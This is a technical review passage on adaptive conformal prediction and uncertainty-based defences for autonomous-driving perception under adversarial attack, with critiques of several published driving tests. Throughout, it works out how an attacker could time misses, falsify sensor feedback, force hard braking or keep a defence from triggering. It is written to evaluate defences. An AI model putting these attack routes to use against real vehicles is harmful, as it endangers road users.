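Split conformal prediction sets its threshold before the drive, so an attack that defeats it on one frame can defeat it on every later frame. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which adjusts the threshold after each observation of whether the prediction set contained the true value. Unlike per-frame robust sets, ACI needs no perturbation budget, but it guarantees only the proportion of sets that miss the true value over a long sequence.

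At frame t, ACI replaces the fixed error rate α with a level α_t. The threshold is the score that a fraction 1 − α_t of the calibration scores do not exceed, so a lower level gives a wider interval. Once the true distance is known, the system sets err_t to 1 if the interval missed it and to 0 otherwise, and computes

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a hit raises the level by 0.001 and a miss lowers it by 0.009, so nine hits cancel one miss. If the level falls below 0, the system reports every possible distance. If it rises above 1, the system reports the empty set.

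### The long-run bound

The guarantee follows from those two extreme cases:

1. When α_t is below 0, the interval contains the truth whatever the attacker does, so the level must rise. When α_t is above 1, the empty set always misses, so the level must fall. Each step is smaller than γ, so α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up T updates gives α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(Tα − M), where M is the number of misses.
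3. Rearranging gives M/T − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT). Inserting the limits from step 1 gives

−(1 − α_1 + γ)/(γT) ≤ M/T − α ≤ (α_1 + γ)/(γT)

For 3,000 frames (100 seconds at 30 frames per second) with α_1 = 0.1, γT is 30. The miss rate can be at most 3.0 percentage points below 10% and at most 0.4 points above it, or between 209 and 311 misses.

No step in the derivation depends on how the images were chosen, so the bound holds even if the attacker knows the network, the scores and the current level, provided that err_t is correct.

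### When the misses happen

The bound limits the number of misses but not their timing. If the miscoverage level starts at 0.1, eleven misses in a row lower it to 0.001, and a twelfth lowers it to −0.008. The interval covers everything only after that twelfth miss. At 30 frames per second, twelve misses give the attacker 0.4 seconds of wrong intervals.

The earlier misses may barely widen the interval. In the attack that made all the ensemble members report about 22 m, the true distance of 15 m had a score of 13.7, but the threshold cannot exceed the largest calibration score while the level is positive. If that largest score is 4, the interval grows only to 20.0–24.0 m before it jumps to cover every distance. Adding recent scores to the calibration set, as Gibbs and Candès do, helps a little. With a window of 500 scores, about ten misses would bring the true distance back inside the interval,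 unless the attacker keeps increasing the error.

If the attack continues on every frame, the level climbs back to zero after eight hits. A miss then lowers it again, and it takes nine more hits to return to zero. Over 100 seconds this produces 310 misses. Coverage is almost exactly 90%, but after the first 0.4 seconds nearly every interval that contains the car's distance includes all possible distances.

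An attacker who wants a collision would do better to wait until the level has risen. On a quiet road, errors are smaller than in the calibration data, so the level rises until the narrower intervals miss 10% of the time. If it settles at 0.5, the attacker can cause 56 misses in a row. These take almost 1.9 seconds, in which a car at 14 m/s travels 26 m. The attacker can also raise the level by increasing the ensemble's spread, which keeps the true value inside the interval. It takes 400 consecutive hits (13 seconds) to raise the level from 0.1 to 0.5.

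The step size determines how long a run of misses can last:

| γ | Misses in a row from α_t = 0.1 | From α_t = 0.5 | From α_t = 1 | Largest excess miss rate over 3,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 23 | 112 | 223 | 0.7 points |
| 0.01 | 12 | 56 | 112 | 0.4 points |
| 0.05 | 3 | 12 | 23 | 0.1 points |

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments, which included predictions of daily stock-market volatility. They warn that a large step can make the prediction sets alternate between too wide and too narrow. A larger step may still be preferable for driving, because the road-patch attack described earlier pushed a car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds or less on average, or 27 frames at this frame rate. With γ = 0.01, a starting level of 0.234 would allow 27 consecutive misses.

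A test should therefore report the worst short period as well as the average. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) measures the largest departure from the target over any window of 100 or 250 steps. In the example that starts at 0.5, an attacker could cause 60 misses in 100 frames. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a similar concentration of errors outside driving, with split conformal prediction. Attacking a chosen 10% of items lowered overall coverage only from 90.1% to 86.0%, which implies a loss of about 41 percentage points on the attacked items.

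ACI also reacts the same way to an interval that misses by 10 cm as to one that misses by 7 m. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) call this "severity-blindness" in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*. They multiply err_t by 1 + βc, where c ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how badly the system has violated a safety constraint, such as a minimum gap. With β = 10 and c = 1, a single miss lowers the level from 0.1 to −0.009, so the next interval covers everything. But c is zero until the car has violated the constraint, so this version can shorten a dangerous episode but may not prevent it.

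### Ruling out trivial intervals

A system could achieve 90% coverage without using its sensor data by predicting the set of all possible distances on 90% of frames and the empty set on the rest. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, use this example to argue that long-run coverage is too weak a requirement. Their method, MVP, groups frames by the range its threshold fell in and aims for the target coverage within each group. A system that alternates between full and empty sets fails this requirement because its coverage is 100% on the frames with full sets and 0% on the others.

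MVP's guarantee holds against an adversary who adapts to everything that has happened so far. It requires only that the scores are not too concentrated in a very narrow range, which engineers can ensure by adding a little noise to them. The coverage error on a group of n frames shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but the constants are large. For a drive as short as 3,000 frames, the main bound with ten threshold ranges exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. Bastani and colleagues mention a variant whose bound grows more slowly with the number of ranges.

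MVP did well in experiments on 20 years of stock data, sorted by score so that each example was harder to cover than the one before. ACI mostly returned the whole range of values, while MVP's thresholds rose with the scores and gave intervals of sensible width.

MVP can also guarantee coverage within chosen groups, such as frames in which the lead car is close. If the system groups frames by the camera's distance estimate, an attacker can move a frame into the wrong group. Grouping by the car's own speed would avoid this problem, but the attacker could still concentrate the permitted misses on the most dangerous moments within a group.

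Maintaining coverage is harder when the intervals must also be short. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) compares online methods with the best fixed interval that achieves the target coverage in hindsight. On arbitrary sequences, any method that keeps its average length within a given factor of that interval's must make several times the permitted αT misses in the worst case. The multiple depends on the factor and on the range of possible lengths. When the examples arrive in random order, a method can keep its intervals short and still achieve nearly the target coverage. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) analyses how correcting the long-run average can move coverage on individual frames away from the target, even without an attacker.

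### Where the true distance could come from

All these guarantees require the system to learn whether each interval contained the truth. A moving car has several possible sources, none of them ideal:

| Source | Likely delay | Exposure to an attack on the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Next camera frame | one frame | full, if the attack continues |
| Camera and radar combined | a few frames | partial |
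| Radar or a depth sensor alone | a few frames | none, but the attacker may target it separately |
| A later view from closer up, corrected for both cars' movement | seconds | full, until the attack ends |
| Human labelling | hours or days | little, but too late for the same drive |

Checking the interval against the next camera frame would be harmful. If the attack makes the car appear 22.0 m away in one frame and 21.9 m in the next, the system counts the interval as correct. The miscoverage level then rises by 0.001 per frame, which narrows the interval around the wrong distance.

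Radar would be a much better check, but if it measured the distance accurately on every frame, the planner could use that measurement directly and would have little need for the camera's interval. ACI is more useful when the second sensor is accurate but slow.

*Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) considers a network that estimates the distance at every pixel from the colour image, because high-resolution depth sensors often take longer than a camera to record a scene. Its method, Rolling Risk Control, extends ACI's update to other measures of error, such as the proportion of pixels whose intervals miss the true depth.

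The network was trained on 6,000 road images, then trained further and calibrated as new frames arrived. On 2,000 later frames, the intervals covered 80.00% of pixels on average, matching the 80% target. Their mean length was 18.04 m. An interval of that length centred on the car at 15 m would run from about 6 to 24 m, although intervals for nearby objects may be shorter. The 20% of pixels that the intervals missed could include the whole car. The experiment also assumed that the true depth arrived after every frame, so it left out the delay that motivated the method.

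Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use adaptive conformal inference (ACI) to predict where other road users or moving objects will be. In this setting, the system can check an earlier prediction against the position it observes now. They tested the method on a drone avoiding a frisbee and used self-driving cars only as a motivating example. The coverage proof applies to predictions one step ahead, although the planner also uses longer ones. The proof also assumes accurate observations, and an attack on the camera could corrupt both the prediction and the observation used to check it.

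### Late and missing feedback

Suppose each frame's result arrives with a delay, so that it can first affect the interval 15 frames, or half a second, later. El Halabi and Brandt show that one natural way to handle this delay splits ACI into 15 interleaved sequences, each updated every fifteenth frame. Starting from a level of 0.1, each sequence allows twelve misses in a row, so an attacker can cause 180 consecutive misses, or six seconds of wrong intervals. The two-sided bound for 3,000 frames also becomes 15 times looser, at about 45 percentage points. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) proposes a similar split for its own method.

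A single shared level, updated whenever a result arrives, works much better. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, prove that the long-run error is then at most

B/(ηT) + (d_max + 1)/T

where B is the range of the threshold, η is the step size and d_max is the longest delay. Applied to the error level, with B = 1, η = 0.01 and d_max = 14, this is 3.8 percentage points. The attacker can cause 26 misses in a row instead of 180: twelve to make the level negative and 14 while the results are on their way.

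The shared level then overshoots, falling to −0.134 by the time all 26 results have arrived. The interval covers every distance for about five seconds, so a planner that brakes for the nearest possible distance would brake throughout. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) finds a similar effect, in which a delay of up to D rounds multiplies the step-size terms in its guarantees by D.

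Delay matters more when conditions change quickly. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations of time-correlated errors, performance depended strongly on the ratio of the delay to the duration of the correlation. An attacker can switch a perturbation on and off faster than the results arrive, so the system would always be reacting to conditions that had already changed.

Some results may never arrive. Wang and Simeone also consider a system that can track only K pending results at once. It chooses at random which to track and gives the results it receives extra weight to make up for the rest. The long-run error then shrinks in proportion to (d_max/T)^{K/(K+1)}, compared with d_max/T when the system can track everything. This works because the system controls the random choice. If an attacker jams the radar whenever the camera is under attack, the misses produce no feedback and the level does not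 fall.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies another kind of partial feedback, in which the system learns the true answer only if the reported set contained it. ACI's basic update still works in this setting, because a missing answer shows that the set did not contain it. In a car, though, a missing radar reading could also mean that the radar failed.

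### False feedback

An attacker who can falsify the feedback can break the guarantee. Each miss reported as a hit raises the level by 0.001 when it should have fallen by 0.009, and the difference of 0.01 allows one more real miss later. Hiding 60 misses over 3,000 frames therefore raises the maximum number of misses from 311 to 371, or 12.4% of frames. If the attacker hides every miss, the guarantee no longer usefully limits the number of misses.

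Random errors have the opposite effect, because hits are much more common than misses and most false reports are therefore false misses. If m is the real miss rate and each report is wrong with probability p, ACI settles where

m(1 − p) + (1 − m)p = α

With α = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the real miss rate is 5.6%. At p = 0.1 it is zero, so the intervals must contain the true value on every frame. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) reports this pattern on small photographs, where random errors made the sets larger and coverage too high. A test with random sensor errors could therefore make ACI appear cautious even though targeted errors would make it unsafe.

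Two remedies address false reports about whether a prediction set contained the truth. The first ignores the report whenever the set is full or empty, because a full set always contains the truth and an empty one never does. This stops the level from drifting far out of range, but false reports still affect ordinary intervals. The second deliberately outputs full or empty sets on some frames to measure how often the feedback is wrong, then corrects later updates. An empty set gives the planner nothing to use, so a car would have to run these checks without letting them affect its driving.

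The second remedy works well if errors are random or if the feedback source stays faulty for long periods. An attacker who recognises which frames are checked can leave the feedback correct on those frames and falsify it on others. For arbitrary errors, the bound includes a term that depends on how often the feedback switches between correct and false within a block of frames, and a longer drive does not reduce that term.

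## Tests of ensemble and conformal methods on driving tasks

Tests on driving tasks could show both whether a prediction set contains the right label and what a car does when the set grows. Experiments on photographs can show only the first. So far, the driving tests that included an attack have measured accuracy, interval width or the car's path, but not coverage.

### Distance to the lead car under FGSM

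Li and colleagues' cruise-control system closely resembles the example of the car at 15 m. Its three networks, based on the image classifiers MobileNet V2, MobileNet V3 and EfficientNet, each estimate the distance from a pair of front-camera images. The researchers collected 29,580 training examples in CARLA on a single map, with one model of lead car and clear midday weather. They calibrated on another 10,000 examples, using the distance error divided by σ as the score.

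Running the three networks took about 14 ms per frame on a desktop graphics processor, well within OpenPilot's 50 ms limit, although a car's computer might be slower. Removing the smallest weights cut the ensemble's memory from 44.3 MB to 33.3 MB and raised the average distance error by only 0.01 m.

Li and colleagues then attacked both images with FGSM. As ε grew, the intervals widened, and the interval length needed for a given coverage rate also increased. Neither result shows how often the system's own interval contained the true distance on attacked images. That depends on whether σ grows as fast as the error. In the running example, covering a 7 m error requires a σ of 3.9 m, so an interval three times as wide as on the clean image would still miss the car.

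The choice of attack may explain some of the widening. FGSM raises the training loss, log σ² + (d − μ)²/σ², and the derivative of this loss with respect to σ² is

(σ² − (d − μ)²) / σ⁴

The loss increases with the reported spread, σ, whenever the distance error is smaller than σ, as it usually is on a clean image. For an estimate of 15.2 m with σ = 0.5 m, a step that raises the loss therefore tends to raise σ. Once the error exceeds σ, the attacker can increase the loss by lowering σ instead, but FGSM stops after one step. Li and colleagues did not test an attack that penalises the spread, so the wider intervals do not show how the ensemble would respond to one.

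The coverage proof assumes exchangeability, which is satisfied by fixing the simulator's settings. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the FGSM images or to the tests in heavy rain and at night. The intervals widened under all of these conditions.

### Wider sets can still lose coverage

Results in simulated bad weather show why wider sets are not enough. In *Beyond Confidence*, Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025) tested conformal sets under rain, fog, snow and motion blur. They present the method as a tool for autonomous vehicles, but they tested it on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), ImageNet and ModelNet40 (three-dimensional object shapes). They did not optimise the disturbances to fool the networks.

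The target was 90% coverage. On CIFAR-100, coverage fell from 92.3% under light motion blur to 77.2% under heavy blur. The average prediction set on this dataset ranged from 1.9 to 6.8 labels across the disturbances, so the sets grew, but not enough to maintain the target coverage. Coverage on ModelNet40 stayed above 84.5%, and on ImageNet it held up in fog but declined gradually under the other disturbances. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that coverage stays above 90% under severe conditions.

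The method has a second threshold, above which the system abstains. Kumar and colleagues set it to maximise the rate of correct abstentions minus the rate of unnecessary ones. On CIFAR-100, abstention rose from 27% to 58% as motion blur increased. On ImageNet, it was about 50% even in mild conditions and reached 63.4% in rain. At the rain rate, a car processing 20 frames a second would get no answer on about 13 of them.

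The abstention score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability of label y, but the formula does not specify which label y is. On the road, it would have to be the predicted label, because the system does not know the true one. If an attack gives a wrong label a probability of 0.99, the score is only 0.01 and the system does not abstain. An attacker can also force abstentions by lowering the top probability.

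### How cruise control responds to a wider interval

Li and colleagues pass their intervals to a controller that plans accelerations for the next three seconds, applies the first one, and makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds. It estimates relative speed from two successive distances. If Δt is the time between them and a is the car's acceleration over that time, the estimate and its spread are

Δv = (μ_now − μ_before)/Δt − aΔt/2

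σ_v = (σ_now + σ_before)/Δt

The speed interval is reliable only if both distance intervals contain the true distances. The guaranteed coverage therefore drops from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, so 80% coverage for each distance guarantees only 60% for the distance and speed together.

Errors in relative speed add up over time. With Δt = 1 s, as in the experiments, and the same σ on both images, the predicted distance i seconds ahead has an interval of

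± qσ(1 + 2i)

After three seconds this is ±7qσ. With q = 1.8, a clean σ of 0.53 m gives ±6.7 m. The earlier attack that raised σ to 1.63 m without changing the mean gives ±20.5 m. The calculation also assumes the lead car keeps a constant speed, so it does not allow for sudden braking.

The controller is meant to keep at least 10 m from the lead car. If q were fixed, the near end of every predicted interval would have to stay beyond 10 m. A large enough σ would then leave no safe plan, and an emergency rule would have to take over.

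To avoid getting stuck in this way, Li and colleagues let the controller choose q along with the accelerations. It minimises

−ρq + (costs of acceleration, jerkiness and missing the desired speeds)

where ρ = 100 sets how strongly the controller prefers a wide safety margin. If the chosen q is negative, the planned path comes within 10 m of the lead car even when the controller ignores uncertainty. Li and colleagues treat this as a case with no safe plan, and the car brakes at 6 m/s², the maximum the controller allows.

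This rule seems to let an attacker trigger hard braking simply by raising σ. The formulas give a less obvious result. For a given plan, the largest possible q is the smallest value of

(predicted distance − 10) / (σ(1 + 2i))

over the three seconds. Raising σ makes q smaller but cannot change its sign for that plan. It also reduces the benefit of a larger gap, because each extra metre adds less to q. Tripling σ has exactly the same effect on the chosen accelerations as dividing ρ by three, so the controller gives less weight to safety when its distance estimates become less certain.

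Suppose the car is 25 m behind another, both are travelling at 14 m/s, the driver has set a speed of 15 m/s, and the car was not accelerating beforehand. The table shows how each controller would respond according to the published formulas and weights. Li and colleagues did not run this test.

| σ on both images | With q fixed at 1.8 | With q chosen by the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 m | no braking needed | slows by 0.2 m/s² |
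| 1.63 m | must brake at about 1.2 m/s² | speeds up by 0.3 m/s² |
| just over 3 m | no safe plan | speeds up by 0.4 m/s² |

If an attacker held σ at 1.63 m, the tested controller would close the gap at about 0.5 m/s. After about half a minute, with the gap just under 12 m, the chosen plan would come within 10 m and q would turn negative. The car would then briefly brake at 6 m/s², although gentle slowing would have been enough. Raising the uncertainty can therefore make the car follow too closely as well as brake too hard.

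An attacker can trigger hard braking more easily by changing the distance estimate itself. If the estimate fell from 25 m to 9 m in one second, the controller would also calculate a closing speed of about 16 m/s, and no allowed plan could keep the car 10 m away.

The controller reports a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, based on the share of calibration scores at or below q. In the example, raising σ to 1.63 m reduces q from about 4.1 to 1.2, which could serve as a warning. However, the proof of this bound has a gap, because conformal coverage holds for a threshold set in advance and the controller chooses q after seeing the images. If it tends to choose a small q on images with unusually large errors, the true probability can be lower than the reported bound.

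In Li and colleagues' main driving test, the car starts too close to the lead car, brakes hard for two seconds, and then matches the lead car's speed as that car slows down. They also demonstrate the controller in weather absent from the training data. The tests suggest that the controller works in ordinary driving, but they do not use FGSM and leave open what the controller does during an attack.

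### Steering past a road patch

Jiao and colleagues give the most direct evidence that an uncertainty estimate can reduce the physical effect of an attack. Their defence for OpenPilot starts when the lane confidence falls below a threshold. It then makes four changes:

1. A second network with Monte Carlo dropout runs 20 times per frame and estimates the spread at 192 points along the lane lines. It still processes about 20 frames a second.
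2. The planner moves each lane line inwards by one standard deviation and gives more weight to the line with less uncertainty. It blends the result with OpenPilot's original path, relying less on that path as confidence falls.
3. The system keeps the outputs from the last seven frames (0.35 seconds) and uses the one with the highest confidence.
4. If the car is travelling above a minimum speed, it brakes at the maximum deceleration.

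In a simulator, the patches pushed the unmodified car 0.8 to 1.2 m sideways. With the defence, the deviation was 0.1 to 0.4 m, a reduction of 55% to 91%. This is below the 0.735 m that counts as leaving a highway lane. Jiao and colleagues varied the position of the patch and let the attack alter between 25% and 100% of its pixels.

A second test used recorded highway video to calculate how the car would have moved at 20 m/s. The undefended car deviated by more than 1.5 m, and the defence reduced this by about 67%. The researchers could not change the car's speed in this test, so the improvement came from steering rather than braking.

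The attacker in these tests knew OpenPilot thoroughly, but the patches came from an existing attack on the unmodified system. An attacker who also knew the defence could add a penalty that keeps the lane confidence above the threshold, and the defence would never start. The stored frames also offer limited protection, because all seven stored outputs could be wrong after the first 0.35 seconds of an effective attack. One of the patches was 96 m long, so a car at 20 m/s would take nearly five seconds to drive over it.

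An attacker has a simpler option against the braking rule than against Li and colleagues' controller. Any pattern that lowers the lane confidence enough makes the car brake as hard as it can, even if the lane estimate stays correct. Jiao and colleagues found that ineffective noise left the confidence stable, so ordinary dirt may not trigger the rule, but they did not test a pattern optimised to trigger it.

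This defence has no conformal step. An interval of one standard deviation either way would contain only about 68% of true lane points, even if the errors were normally distributed and the estimated spread were correct. The tests measure the car's position, not how often the true lane lay within the interval.

### Detecting vehicles from shared lidar data

A conformal threshold can also adjust the uncertainty of object boxes. Huang and colleagues tested this in TUQCP, a defence for vehicles that share data from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Sharing lets a vehicle detect objects hidden from its own sensors, but it also lets an attacker send false data through another vehicle.

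The tests used V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset of traffic at intersections. Two of the six participants were attackers, who altered the data they shared with 25 steps of PGD. In DiscoNet, one of the detectors tested, vehicles share features that a network computes from lidar data. The perturbation budget of 0.5 applies to these features, so it is not comparable to a budget for pixels.

TUQCP adds an output that estimates the spread of each box's position, trains the detector on attacked data, and uses conformal prediction to rescale the spread for 90% coverage. The table shows DiscoNet's average precision, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

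| Version of DiscoNet | No attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.8 | 25.3 |
| With uncertainty output | 68.8 | 40.9 |
| With uncertainty output and adversarial training | not reported | 45.1 |
| Full TUQCP | 54.5 | 47.7 |

The full defence recovered about half of the precision lost to the attack, but it lowered precision by 16 points when there was no attack. The uncertainty output alone gave most of the benefit and reduced that loss to two points. Rescaling an interval after detection should not change average precision, so the remaining 2.6-point gain under attack may come from differences in training or from chance.

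For a detector that used only one vehicle's data, TUQCP raised precision under attack from 22.5 to 31.5. This smaller gain is more relevant to a car that drives without data from other vehicles.

The choice of attack used in training mattered a great deal. Huang and colleagues varied the budget and measured the resulting detectors with and without an attack:

| Budget ε | No attack | PGD attack |
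|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| 0.5 | 54.5 | 47.7 |
| 0.9 | 17.7 | 17.7 |

The paper attributes the low precision at ε = 0.9 to the strength of the attack. But the detector did equally badly without an attack, so the more likely cause is training on such strong perturbations.

Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to TUQCP, but their PGD attacks target only the class, the position of the box, or both. None is designed to keep the reported spread low while moving the box, or to widen the intervals on a correct detection. The tests therefore show how well the detector resists white-box attacks on its predicted classes and boxes, not how well it resists adaptive attacks on its uncertainty estimates.

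The result tables do not give a coverage rate. They report two measures of fit that are nearly identical, one of which averages

(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

where y is a true coordinate of the box and ŷ is the estimate. Under attack this was 467 for the full defence. The logarithm can explain only a small part of such a large number, so the squared errors must have averaged more than 900 times the reported variance. A few boxes with large errors and tiny spreads could produce most of that average. Even so, it gives no reason to assume that 90% of the intervals contained the true position.

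The conformal guarantee would not apply in any case. The published training objective includes the calibration examples, but the guarantee's rank argument holds only if the network is fixed before those examples are used. The algorithm also perturbs the training data but not the calibration data, so attacked test examples are not exchangeable with the calibration set.

### Agreement on a sign that has disappeared

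In their stop-sign tests, Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) show how disagreement among five detectors changes as a simulated car approaches the sign at 30 mph. The detectors pass if their average probability reaches 0.75 while the car is at least 25.55 m away, its stopping distance on a dry road, and then stays above 0.75.

The tests covered 972 combinations of weather, light and obstructions, then 1,056 harsher ones. In one clear-weather scenario, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. The average probability was close to zero at 25.55 m and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 m, too late for a comfortable stop. The detectors disagreed strongly over much of the distance between those points. In that scenario, disagreement was a sign of a problem, but it appeared only after the car had reached its stopping distance.

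A more worrying scenario had clear weather, but the researchers had changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour. From 43.55 to 34.55 m, the average probability was about 0.65 and the detectors disagreed widely. At 31.55 m the average fell to about 0.15, and the disagreement narrowed because all the detectors gave the sign a low probability. An alarm based on disagreement would therefore have been less likely to go off just when the detectors were missing the sign. At the stopping distance the average had recovered only to 0.40.

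The five detectors have different designs but were all trained on the same dataset, so they can share weaknesses. The harsher tests also included graffiti and adversarial patches from earlier papers, but the researchers did not optimise these against the five detectors. A patch optimised against all five might hide the sign for longer.

The pass mark is too lenient in rain. Vassilev and colleagues use a stopping distance of 25.55 m in all weather, although their formula gives 50.7 m on a wet road. Some rainy scenarios that pass might still leave too little room to stop.

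### Comparison of the tests

Several of these studies give the attacker access to the network, but none describes an attack optimised against the network's uncertainty alarm or intervals. In the 2026 tests of AdROD and in the COLEP tests, both on traffic signs, the attackers came closer to this by targeting the additional networks as well as the main one. The COLEP tests also measured coverage.

| Study | Task | Disturbance | Attacker's knowledge of the defence | Main result | Coverage under attack |
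|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | distance to a lead car | FGSM on two camera images | uses network gradients, does not target the interval | intervals widen as ε grows | not reported |
| Jiao and colleagues | lane centring | optimised road patch | knows OpenPilot, patch not adapted to the defence | deviation falls from 0.8–1.2 m to 0.1–0.4 m | not reported |
| Huang and colleagues | vehicle detection from shared lidar data | PGD by two of six participants | full access, does not target the uncertainty | precision under attack rises from 25.3 to 47.7 | not reported |
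| Kumar and colleagues | classification of photographs and 3D shapes | rain, fog, snow and blur | no attacker | coverage falls as low as 77.2% | not tested |
| Vassilev and colleagues | stop-sign detection | weather, obstructions, altered signs and existing patches | nothing optimised against the ensemble | detectors can agree on missing the sign | no prediction sets |
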